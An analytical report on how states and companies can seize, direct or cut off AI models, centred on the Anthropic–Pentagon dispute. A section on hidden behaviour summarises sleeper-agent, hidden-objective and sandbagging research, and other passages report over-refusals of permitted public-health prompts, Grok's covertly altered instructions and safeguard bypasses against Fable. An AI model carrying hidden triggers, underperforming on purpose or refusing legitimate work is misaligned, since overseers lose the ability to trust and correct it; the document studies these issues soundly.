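A company that defies the act risks criminal penalties, so it would probably comply under protest and ask a court to intervene within days. The act also depends on Congress renewing it. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. However, the administration was still planning to use the act's funding in October to increase fuel refining (CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*).

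### Emergencies, wires and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is mainly for use against foreigners. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and can then block dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, for instance by forbidding American cloud companies to serve a particular Chinese developer. In January 2021 President Trump used the act to order rules that would require cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities.

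The act gives the president much less power over an American developer with American customers. It also exempts personal communications and informational materials, which helped TikTok defeat Trump's restrictions in court in 2020. Blocking only freezes property, and the president can confiscate it only during hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners he considers responsible. Early in 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which he had based on the act, so judges are likely to be wary of other novel uses.

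Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 comes closer to a power of seizure. Once the president proclaims a war or threat of war, he can close any wire communication facility or have a government department take control of it, as long as the government pays the owner. A lesser emergency is enough for radio stations, and President Roosevelt used that power within days of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

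No court has decided whether a data centre is a facility for wire communication under section 706. Its cables and switches probably count, but its processors may not, because training a model is not mainly transmission. The legally safer use of the section would be to disconnect a data centre from the network. That would stop users from reaching the models it hosts, but would not give the government control of them.

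Export controls can stop a model's weights from leaving the country. In January 2025 the Biden administration required a licence to export the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, unless anyone could download them. The Trump administration dropped this control, but its June order against Anthropic restricted a single company's models without a general rule. Such restrictions can also apply within a company, because American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. These controls can cut a developer off from most of its market, but they do not entitle the government to use the model.

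### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three. No statute authorised the seizure, and five years earlier Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in labour disputes and decided against it.

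Courts usually apply the test from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its wishes. War does not change this by itself, since Truman lost the case during the Korean War.

A president who seized a data centre without a statute would be in a weak legal position. The Defense Production Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A 1948 conscription law still allows the president to take over a plant whose operator refuses to fill an order for articles or materials for the armed forces. The Pentagon might use that law against a chip factory in Arizona, but it would have difficulty arguing that a language model counts as a plant.

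### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A state needs far less legal authority to refuse to buy from a company than to seize its property. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried to use this ordinary freedom against Anthropic in their dispute.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the history. In July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do and had no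 technical means of enforcing the limits.

That autumn, in talks about a new deployment, the department asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. It also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

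On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a risk to the military supply chain and stop the government and its contractors from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. It is hard to reconcile calling Anthropic a security risk with needing Claude enough to compel its supply.

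Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act.

Hegseth's announcement could have done much more damage than the loss of a $200 million agreement. Anthropic's main hosts, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all sell cloud services to the military. Read literally, his order would have made them choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, so the Pentagon's power over procurement would have threatened Anthropic's access to compute. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company feared losing billions of dollars of revenue in 2026.

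In early March Hegseth made the designation formal under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove Claude from its systems within 180 days. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote the memorandum justifying the designation on 2 March. Two days later he emailed Amodei about the contract and said "I think we are very close here". Anthropic sued on 9 March. It had to bring two cases because the 2018 law sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. A company has 60 days to file there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

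| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
| Early order | 26 March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: left the exclusion in force |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by 2-1 |
| View of the motive | Retaliation for public criticism | No unlawful retaliation |

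In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin pointed out that section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are opaque, and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with a deployed model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and its evidence was mostly the company's statements to the press. Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech and its right to a hearing. She blocked Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, but accepted that the department could choose its own AI supplier.

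The appeals court in Washington gave the Pentagon much more latitude. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took seriously the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In April the same three judges had declined to suspend the exclusion because they did not want to manage how the department obtained AI during a war. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

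The rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its supply chain but stop the administration from extending that exclusion to the rest of the government and its contractors. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends the Pentagon's position by arguing that a supplier embedded in military systems should not have a veto over lawful operations. That is a good reason to change suppliers, but a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

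The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. In April, while the dispute was in court, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun using the model. Excluding the company was most practical for work that other developers' models could do. Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors, and several had reportedly accepted its terms.

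### Requests that companies find hard to refuse

A threat can work without a court deciding whether it is lawful. Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth only needed to make his threat to use the Defense Production Act credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour, even if he could not win in court. The threat failed with Anthropic, but a company with less money or a weaker commitment to its restrictions might have given in.

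The government can also simply ask developers to pause work. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's AI testing centre that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies did so.

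On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but that these posed no immediate threat. The companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they did not announce a pause. The White House promoted the statement. The companies had volunteered the information and had their own reasons for caution, so the episode is better evidence of cooperation than of coercion.

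VandeHei also reports, without naming sources, that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If he is right, officials can delay a frontier model without publishing a rule or giving reasons that a judge could review. A company could refuse, but the same government decides on its export licences and military contracts. Such informal pressure may prevent a dangerous release, but an official could also use it to favour one developer over another, and outsiders would have trouble noticing.

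### China and Britain

Chinese companies have fewer ways to resist. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to cooperate with state intelligence work. The National Defence Mobilisation Law lets the state requisition civilian property, with compensation, once the national legislature's standing committee has decided on mobilisation. The Communist Party controls the courts, so a company is unlikely to win a ruling like Lin's. Beijing often doesn't need a formal order, as when it discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20.

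In October 2026 China also drafted restrictions on exporting the weights of frontier models, in Announcement No. 48. The abandoned American control applied above a training-compute threshold and exempted published weights. China has more at stake in how it treats publication, because its developers make the strongest open-weight models. If China stopped them from publishing their best models, American developers would face less competition from free models and keep their exclusive capabilities for longer. Models already published would stay in circulation.

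Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers block, alter or undo a deal that gives someone control of a company or an asset, if they believe the deal endangers national security. Assets include ideas and information as well as buildings. In 2022 ministers stopped the University of Manchester from licensing its vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company, and they could probably block the sale of a model's weights too. Later that year they ordered Nexperia to sell at least 86 per cent of a chip factory in Newport. But the act applies only when someone acquires something, so ministers could not use it to redirect a British data centre to government work while its ownership stayed the same.

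### Running what the state has seized

Truman's seizure changed very little inside the steel mills. Commerce Secretary Sawyer told the companies' own presidents to keep running them for the government, and the same workers kept making steel. When the Supreme Court returned the mills to their owners, the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks. Truman needed the managers and workers to cooperate even while he held the mills.

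A government that seized an AI company's property would depend on different people for different tasks. It may not need the developer to run a finished model. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic only supplied Claude, while cloud companies and the department tested and deployed it. A government with a copy of the weights and a cooperative cloud company could probably keep a model working for months. If it seized a data centre against the owner's wishes, it would also need engineers who knew that site's network, cooling and software, and might have to hire them from the owner.

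Improving the model is much harder. According to the district court's order, Claude can't be updated like ordinary software, and Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one. A seized model would therefore soon fall behind. If task lengths keep doubling every 5.5 months, as Mozilla estimated, a model frozen for 11 months would handle tasks only a quarter as long as those the newest model could handle. To keep up, the government would need the developer's researchers, its training data and a lot of compute. The government can use the Defense Production Act to make a company accept a contract, but not to stop the company's researchers from resigning.

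The government has few experts of its own. According to VandeHei, the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the strongest models for dangerous abilities, and testing a finished model takes far fewer people than building the next one. A government could recruit researchers with money or appeals to patriotism, as it has for weapons programmes, but that would take time, and some would refuse.

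A state needs much less cooperation to stop a model than to use it. Officials can order a company to suspend access, or have a data centre's network connection cut, without understanding how the model works.

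## Who can direct a deployed model: its trainer, its host or its operator?

When several companies share control of a model, the one that can stop it may not be able to steer it, just as a government may be able to shut down a model that it could never improve. The trainer produced the weights, the host runs the computers, and the operator sets the model up and gives users access to it. One company may do several of these jobs. OpenAI, for example, trains and operates ChatGPT but rents much of its compute from others.

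### The means of direction

Training sets a model's habits, such as what it refuses to do, whose instructions it follows and how it handles a disputed question. The trainer can change these habits later by releasing a new version. Customers can sometimes change them too by fine-tuning the model, which means briefly training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, so a customer needs either a copy of the weights or a service that will fine-tune the model for them.

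System instructions are text that the operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. An operator can rewrite them in minutes without changing the model's weights, and the model receives the new version with the next request. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that read prompts and answers and block or redirect some of them. Anthropic's Fable uses safeguards like these to pass certain questions to a weaker model.

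Access keys are codes that a customer's software sends with each request. A company that cancels a key cuts off only that customer, whereas switching off the computers stops the model for everyone who relies on them. Logs record what users asked and how the model answered, so whoever holds them can monitor how people use the model.

Who has which of these tools depends on where the model runs:

| Arrangement | Who can change its behaviour | Who can watch its use | Who can stop it |
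|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Developer, at any time; an outside operator, through instructions | Developer; operator, for its own users | Developer; the owner of any rented computers; operator, for its own users |
| Third-party cloud | Developer, through new versions; operator, through instructions and sometimes fine-tuning; cloud company, through filters | Cloud company and operator; developer, if the contract allows | Cloud company; operator, for its own users |
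| Isolated government network | Government and its contractors, through instructions; developer, only through new versions | Government and its contractors | Government and its contractors |
| Downloaded open weights | Whoever has the copy | Whoever runs the copy | Whoever runs the copy; nobody can stop all copies |

A developer has the most control on its own service, where it can replace the model, rewrite the instructions or suspend a customer without asking anyone. It gives up some of this control on a third-party cloud. In Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, Amazon keeps the models in its own accounts and, according to its documentation, does not by default let their developers see customers' prompts. A cloud company could in theory tamper with a model it runs, since the weights pass through its machines, but it would break its contract and would lose customers if they found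 out.

### No switch on the classified network

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about the issue in the third row of the table. In the memorandum justifying the company's designation as a supply-chain risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

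According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's part in deploying Claude on military systems ends when it hands the model to the department or a contractor. The model then stays the same until someone replaces it, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. Anthropic's own executives supplied this account, which would normally be a reason for caution, but the government had the model on its own systems and offered no evidence that they were wrong.

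The government changed its argument. On 17 March 2026 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he wrote only about the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the department's "true concern" and that the department feared Anthropic would "poison" a future version.

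Two episodes, neither involving a technical control, explain some of the distrust. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the company's limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites press reports from the court record that the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and its chief executive told the department he had no objection to that use of Claude.

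### What the two courts made of it

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin gave a lot of weight to the customer's ability to check what it receives. Cloud companies and the department test each new Claude model before approving it, using prompts that imitate the intended work, and the department decides when to install it. The government gave no evidence that these tests would miss a sabotaged update. It was also auditing the Anthropic software it already had, and did not claim to have found any tampering. Lin added that the risk was not specific to Anthropic, because many suppliers of defence software could try to hide something harmful in an update.

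The majority on the appeals court in Washington was more concerned with the models the department would need next. Anthropic argued that it had no remote "kill switch". Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's answer that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had taken the same view at the hearing in May. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, he said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the department would need three months later. He was also willing to set aside the kill switch, because the model would still be unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called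 the model a "fundamental black box".

The result depended heavily on the wording of the law. The statute before the appeals court covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean only arranging or controlling something skilfully, and "deny" to mean declining to grant it, so Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that, under this reading, any supplier willing to enforce limits the department considered unreasonable would certainly count as a manipulator. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law in her case, so the two courts could reach opposite results without disagreeing about how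 Claude works.

The majority was right that a trainer keeps its influence for as long as the customer needs new versions, but this is true of every developer. They all train their models to refuse some requests, so a rival that had signed the Pentagon's terms could still supply a model that refused an order.

Changing the contract would not have removed this risk, because if Claude refused to work mid-operation, the likely cause would be its training. The government came close to admitting this when it told Lin's court that it feared secret changes to the model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights".

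A harmless version of the problem had already occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The agency could at least see that the model was refusing, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the refusals once it found out about them.

### What stays in the weights

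Some trained habits are much harder to see. A model's weights store both its abilities and its dispositions, so a customer cannot find these habits in a separate file and delete them. Anyone who buys, steals or seizes the weights gets both, along with any hidden loyalty of the kind Forethought describes. Such a loyalty would need no connection to the developer, so isolating the network would not disable it.

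Testing is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, a customer that tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the problem. If users then send a million prompts a day, it will occur about once a day. Tests based on the customer's real work make detection more likely, but they may still miss a behaviour that depends on a cue known only to the trainer.

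*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) studied models with a harmful behaviour that appeared only in response to a cue. Standard safety training methods failed to remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. One method, which trains a model on deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, made some models better at recognising the exact cue. These models looked safer in tests but still behaved harmfully when given the cue.

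Looking inside the model is more promising. Researchers at Anthropic later found that a simple statistical test of these models' internal activity could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. But the researchers had deliberately trained the models to misbehave, and they warned that deception with another origin might look different.

Auditors also need good access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams with the weights and the training data identified the aim. The fourth team failed; it could only prompt the model, as an ordinary customer would.

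Removing a behavior can sometimes be easier than detecting it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors could not reliably identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests, yet retraining a model on a single correct example of the task restored its full performance. That helps an auditor who knows which task to check, but a hidden loyalty might concern a situation nobody has thought of.

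Obvious behavior is much easier to remove than hidden behavior. The researchers who stripped the safety training from Llama 2 for $200 knew exactly what they wanted to change. A customer with the weights can therefore remove refusals it dislikes far more confidently than it can rule out a secret loyalty. There is no public evidence that any leading developer has built such a loyalty into a commercial model, but customers have to take its absence partly on trust.

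### Whose instructions the model follows

The trainer also decides how far a model should obey everyone else. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train Claude. Under this constitution, Claude should trust Anthropic most, then operators, then users, though this is not a strict ranking. Claude should treat an operator somewhat like a reasonable employer, and follow unusual instructions if they plausibly have a legitimate business reason.

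A bank could therefore restrict Claude to banking questions without explaining why. But it could not turn Claude against the bank's customers, and Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a similar order, called the chain of command. In the September 2025 version, the highest rules, which include a ban on helping to make biological weapons, apply whatever anyone else instructs. OpenAI's other system rules come next, followed by the operator's instructions and then the user's. (OpenAI calls operators "developers" because they develop products with its models.) Defaults that operators and users can change come last. Instructions in a web page or document that the model reads have no authority of their own.

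Neither company includes the host when it ranks whose instructions its model should follow. Amazon can switch off a copy of Claude running on its machines, but Anthropic does not train Claude to treat Amazon's wishes as instructions unless Amazon is also the operator.

Anthropic's constitution also limits the company itself. Claude should refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It should also stop helping if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights. These limits would still apply after Anthropic had lost control of a copy, but only as far as the training works, and Anthropic could train another model without them. The constitution covers Claude models for general use, and Anthropic has said that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

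### What a few lines of text did to Grok

Operators can change a model's public behaviour much faster than trainers can. In February 2025, users discovered that the instructions for Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, included a line telling it to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the line.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation at about 3.15 that morning. In some replies Grok cast doubt on the claim or revealed that it had been instructed to discuss it, so the new instructions had not completely overridden its training. xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions and stop employees from changing them without review.

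In July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to a software change that had added old instructions, including not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post it was answering. The instructions were active for 16 hours. xAI said the underlying language model did not cause the behavior.

xAI trained Grok, operated it and owned X, so it had more freedom than an operator that depends on another company's model. But if its explanations are true, a single employee could twice change what Grok told the public without the company's approval. People noticed because the results were so crude. A slight slant on one political question would be much harder to spot, especially if the operator gave it only to users in one region, and outsiders would not have the logs to look for it.

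### Before deployment, in use and in a dispute

Before deployment, the trainer has most of the control over the model. It chooses how the model tends to behave and how much operators can change that behavior. A large customer can influence these choices, as national security agencies did when Anthropic made Claude Gov for them. Smaller customers can usually only test the model and decide whether to buy it.

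The operator has the most day-to-day control over a deployed model. It writes the instructions, chooses the tasks and decides what to do with the answers, within the limits set by training. The host can interrupt this work but has little control over its content.

In a dispute, whoever controls the computers or the connection to them has the first advantage. After Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, the government's personnel office blocked it immediately, and the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks. Neither agency needed Anthropic's cooperation. When a model runs on the developer's own service, the developer has the advantage, because it can cut off an operator by canceling the operator's key.

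On an isolated network, the trainer's leverage comes after deployment, when the customer needs a new version and no other developer sells a model nearly as good.

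## What happened when technology gatekeepers cut off their customers?

A company that controls the computers or the access keys can cut off a customer in minutes, but the customer may find another supplier, go to court or make a deal. Since 2019, technology companies have cut off some well-known customers to hold back a rival, to enforce their own rules (often after a public outcry), or because a state told them to.

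### Cutting off a rival

AI coding tools are vulnerable to cutoffs because many resell other companies' models. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, one of these tools, less than five days' notice that it would lose most of its direct access to Claude. Press reports said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan gave that prospect as a major reason for the cutoff, according to *AI providers have already used their control over access* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a survey that ChatGPT wrote. Windsurf could still get some Claude capacity through other companies that hosted the model, but not enough for all its users. OpenAI's purchase fell through, and in July another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf. Anthropic restored Windsurf's access about six weeks after cutting it off.

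That August, Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken a ban on using the service to build a competing product. This can't have hurt OpenAI much, since it has its own models.

A year later OpenAI decided to cut off the coding tool Cursor after SpaceX, which owns xAI, bought it. SpaceX completed the $60 billion purchase on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not give it Astra, its next model. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said that its contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of owner, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed. It also said that Elon Musk's companies had a history of breaking contracts, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms. xAI had used OpenAI's models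 to help train its own.

Cursor could have managed without OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models made up only 5 per cent of Cursor's AI traffic (Hart, 2026, *OpenAI Terminates Cursor Model Supply After SpaceX's $60 Billion Acquisition*). Cursor had also been offering Grok 4.5, which it built with xAI, since July, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). Programmers could also have kept using OpenAI's models inside Cursor by paying OpenAI directly.

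OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived on 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). Cursor, now called Grok Build, got all the GPT-6 models, including Astra, and OpenAI got stronger protections over how others may use its models' output. OpenAI never switched off the models Cursor already had. Withholding the newest one may have been enough to get better terms, but the agreement isn't public, so it is hard to tell which side gave up more.

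A distributor can also shut out a developer. Meta's new terms for businesses on WhatsApp excluded other companies' general-purpose AI assistants. Hetzscholdt reports that the European Commission ordered Meta to let them back in on the old terms while it investigated.

### Rules and public pressure

After rioters stormed the US Capitol in January 2021, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network popular with President Trump's supporters, from their app stores. Amazon, which hosted Parler, gave the company about a day's notice and shut it down on the night of 10 January, saying Parler had failed to remove posts that encouraged violence. Parler sued, but a judge refused to order Amazon to resume hosting it.

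Parler's chief executive had said the company avoided Amazon's proprietary software so that it could move easily. That didn't help much, because other suppliers were abandoning Parler too. Parler returned on a smaller company's servers on 15 February, after five weeks offline, and Apple readmitted its app in May.

Microsoft moved much more slowly against an Israeli military unit. On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibit this and hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September, seven weeks after the article, it enforced those terms by disabling "a set of services" to the unit (Smith (2025), in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). But the article had given the unit warning, and the unit had reportedly moved the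 data out of Microsoft's European data centre within days.

In January 2026 Apple got xAI to change Grok without removing it from the App Store. Users were producing sexualised images of real women with Grok, and Apple privately told xAI that it might remove the app. Apple rejected xAI's first attempt at a fix and accepted the second, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Meanwhile, three US senators had publicly criticised Apple and Google for doing nothing. In a statement, Senator Ron Wyden's office contrasted the two companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed other apps.

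### Orders from a state

In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, and Google stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Phones already sold kept working. The change had little effect on buyers in China, where Google's services were already unavailable, but in Europe a phone without Google's app store was hard to sell. Huawei put its own operating system, HarmonyOS, on phones in 2021, and a 2024 version stopped running Android apps. The later loss of TSMC's chips also damaged Huawei's phone business, so Google's withdrawal doesn't account for all of that business's decline.

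The International Criminal Court's case is more disputed. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service (Quell, 2025, in *Trump’s sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal’s work*). His bank accounts in Britain were also frozen.

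Microsoft's president denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. Both versions could be true, because one man can lose his account while the court keeps its service. Techzine reports that Microsoft was in contact with the court when the account was "disconnected", but it remains unclear who disconnected it.

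In July 2025 Microsoft cut off Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft, days after the European Union sanctioned the refiner. Neither Indian nor American sanctions required this. Nayara arranged email through an Indian provider and sued in Delhi, complaining that it could not reach its own data. Microsoft restored the service about eight days after suspending it.

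That October Apple removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of American immigration agents, after the US attorney general demanded it. People who already had the app could still use it, but its developer had no other practical way to offer it to new iPhone users in the United States.

The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in, hosts and competes with Anthropic. The researchers had found prompts that got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code exploiting a flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit.

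Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Amazon said governments often ask for its advice on security risks, and that it doesn't discuss the details. There is no public evidence that Amazon wanted the models suspended.

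Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to important new models and some of its compute for testing. It trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Anthropic says the government's testers consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If so, the suspension did little to improve security, and the government mainly gained a better chance to test future models.

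### How fast the targets recovered

| Target and layer | Who acted, and why | Recovery | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf (models) | Anthropic, to avoid supplying a rival | 6 weeks | Windsurf had a new owner |
| Cursor (models) | OpenAI, over a rival's purchase and past breaches | Kept existing models; got Astra after 3 months | Stronger protections for OpenAI |
| Parler (cloud) | Amazon, under its rules after a riot | 5 weeks | Moved to a smaller host |
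| Israeli unit (cloud) | Microsoft, under its rules after press reports | Reportedly moved its data before the cut-off | Lost some Microsoft services |
| Huawei (phone software) | Google, because of US controls | 2 years to put its own system on phones | Lost many foreign buyers |
| Court prosecutor (email) | Microsoft, by staff accounts, after US sanctions | Moved to Proton Mail | Court planned to leave Microsoft |
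| Nayara (cloud and email) | Microsoft, after EU sanctions | 8 days | Service restored |
| Fable 5 users (models) | Anthropic, on US orders | 19 days | Stricter filters, more government testing |

A cut-off should work fastest on a target without a second supplier. Parler fits this expectation because most of its suppliers left at once, and ICEBlock fits it too. Cursor is consistent with it as the opposite case, since it had plenty of other models and so no urgent problem.

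A second supplier helps only if it can provide what the customer would miss. Windsurf had models from several companies, but many of its users wanted Claude and didn't consider a competitor's model a substitute. Nayara replaced its email within days but still needed Microsoft to give back its data.

Warning time matters about as much. The Israeli unit could get its data out because Microsoft spent weeks on a review, while Parler had a day's warning. A long notice period is therefore valuable even to a customer that never needs to leave.

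The Fable order is odd because it took the model away from users, while the government needed to persuade Anthropic. Users could switch to Anthropic's older models, which Anthropic kept running, or to a competitor's. Anthropic had no alternative because only the US government could permit it to serve foreigners from the United States. It accepted the new conditions in less than three weeks, though it still disagreed with the order.

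### Acting against one's own government

American companies rarely cut off their own government, and they usually comply when it tells them to cut off someone else. Google complied by cutting off Huawei, and Apple by cutting off ICEBlock. Anthropic called the Fable order a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same evening. Siddiqui (2026), in *US government forces Anthropic to pull its advanced AI models*, compares that order with the listing of Huawei, but points out that Huawei was foreign, whereas this time the US government was in effect recalling an American product.

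Microsoft's action against the Israeli unit is only a partial exception, because the unit belongs to an American ally rather than to Microsoft's own government. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is closer to a full exception, but Anthropic left the existing service running, and the Pentagon ended the relationship. Twitter's ban on Trump in January 2021, two days before Amazon shut down Parler, is harder to dismiss because he was still president. But he had only 12 days left in office, which must have made it easier for both companies to act.

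Nayara is a different kind of exception because Microsoft, an American company, acted on European sanctions against an Indian one. A cloud company that operates in many countries may therefore follow a foreign government's rules as well as its own government's. A customer in India might reasonably worry about laws it has no say in, made in both Brussels and Washington.

### Do customers leave?

Each cut-off should teach customers to spread their risks, and those who fear a state do seem to learn this. Huawei built its own operating system. The International Criminal Court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, while the US government was thought to be considering sanctions on the whole court (Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*). heise online's *Criminal Court* quotes critics saying "We urgently need alternatives".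 After the Fable suspension, *Fable's Return and Fallout* similarly argued that countries have a strong reason to develop their own models if Washington can take American ones away.

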